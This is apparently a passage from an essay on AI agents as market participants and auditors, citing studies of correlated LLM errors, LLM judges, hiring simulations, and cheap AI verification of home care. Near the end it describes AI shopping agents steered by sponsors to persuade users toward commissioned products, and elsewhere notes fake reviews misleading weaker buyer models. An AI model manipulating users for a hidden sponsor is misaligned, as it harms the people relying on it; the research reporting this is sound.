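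Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. In one set of results, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

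That 60% describes only cases where two models are both wrong, so it can't be used as a correlation of 0.6 in the formula, which depends on how often both are wrong about the same case. When the only question is whether a company's accounts are fraudulent, two auditors that are both wrong always agree. These results aren't enough to calculate the correlation for AI auditors, but they suggest that hiring a second AI company won't make the errors independent.

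Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The models it overrated most were often from its own company. If Wrenfield's software mistakenly classified a fall as minor, an auditor built on the same model might well agree.

In a hiring simulation, each employer used AI to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap shows that 20 separate decisions can vary very little, and the decisions of 20 AI investors judging the same company might not vary much more.

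### Checks that cost almost nothing

The economist Ronald Coase argued that using a market is expensive because people have to find one another, bargain and enforce agreements. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cut these costs sharply. Agents could also make it cheaper to find out what people want, verify who they are and enforce contracts, which would allow kinds of market that are impractical today.

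This could matter a great deal to Wrenfield's patients. Suppose Medicare had an AI system phone all 4,000 families every month to ask how long the visits lasted and whether anyone had fallen. At $1 a call, this would cost $48,000 a year, less than 1% of the $6 million Wrenfield saves by cutting visits short. Medicare wouldn't have to rely on a sample or wait three years for an inspection.

Families' own agents could go further by sharing what they learn. If agents for thousands of families pooled data on visit lengths and falls at every home-care agency in a state, they could estimate how many falls the shorter visits cause. They would have to account for some agencies having frailer patients, and families would have to agree to share medical details. Home care would then be less of a credence good, and a good agency could show its quality to win patients.

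Some evidence supports this optimism. In the Microsoft study, fake awards and invented reviews often misled weaker models but had little effect on frontier models. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, buyers almost always chose capable programs as long as the descriptions were reasonably honest. Clear instructions can improve even a weak model's choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when researchers told it to put price first, up from 48%.

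Inexpensive checks also have side effects. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion. For example, families who got monthly calls from Medicare, three insurers and a dozen researchers would soon stop answering. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some sellers to make their prices harder to compare.

Better product comparison doesn't always lower prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an AI assistant that shows each shopper the two products that suit them best. A mid-range product may then appear beside a premium one for some shoppers and beside a cheap one for others. Its maker must charge everyone the same price, so a cut to attract thrifty shoppers would also reduce what it earns from the rest. It may instead give up on the thrifty shoppers and keep its price high, which lets the premium maker charge more too.

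### Whom the checker works for

Cheap AI scrutiny helps only if the AI doing the checking works for the person relying on it. A family looking for home care, for example, might use a free AI agent from a company that takes a commission from home care agencies. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users can't see whether an agent has a reason to promote sponsored products, and that its supplier has no incentive to tell them.

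Such an agent could be very persuasive. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. People picked sponsored books much more often when an AI actively recommended them in conversation than when the books appeared in ordinary search results. But they were not significantly less likely to keep the book when offered $1 instead, so the persuasion may not have left them with books they valued less. A patient could lose far more than the price of a book if an agent recommends a bad home care agency.

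Customers can't easily correct this by switching agents, since the people in Project Deal didn't notice when theirs was worse. A family could pay for its agent directly, or the law could require agents to put their users' interests first, as it does for some financial advisers. Auditors have a similar conflict when the company they audit chooses and pays them, even if the auditor is software.

The checker also has to reason differently from the system it checks and use different information. Tang and colleagues tested buyers running on models from two companies, and both did little better than chance on Amazon once the sellers' descriptions had become nearly identical. No buyer model could have recovered the information missing from those descriptions. The researchers suggest that the platform, which can see what each program returns, should publish those records beside the sellers' claims.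 Medicare could similarly publish falls recorded in hospital claims next to the rate each home care agency reports.
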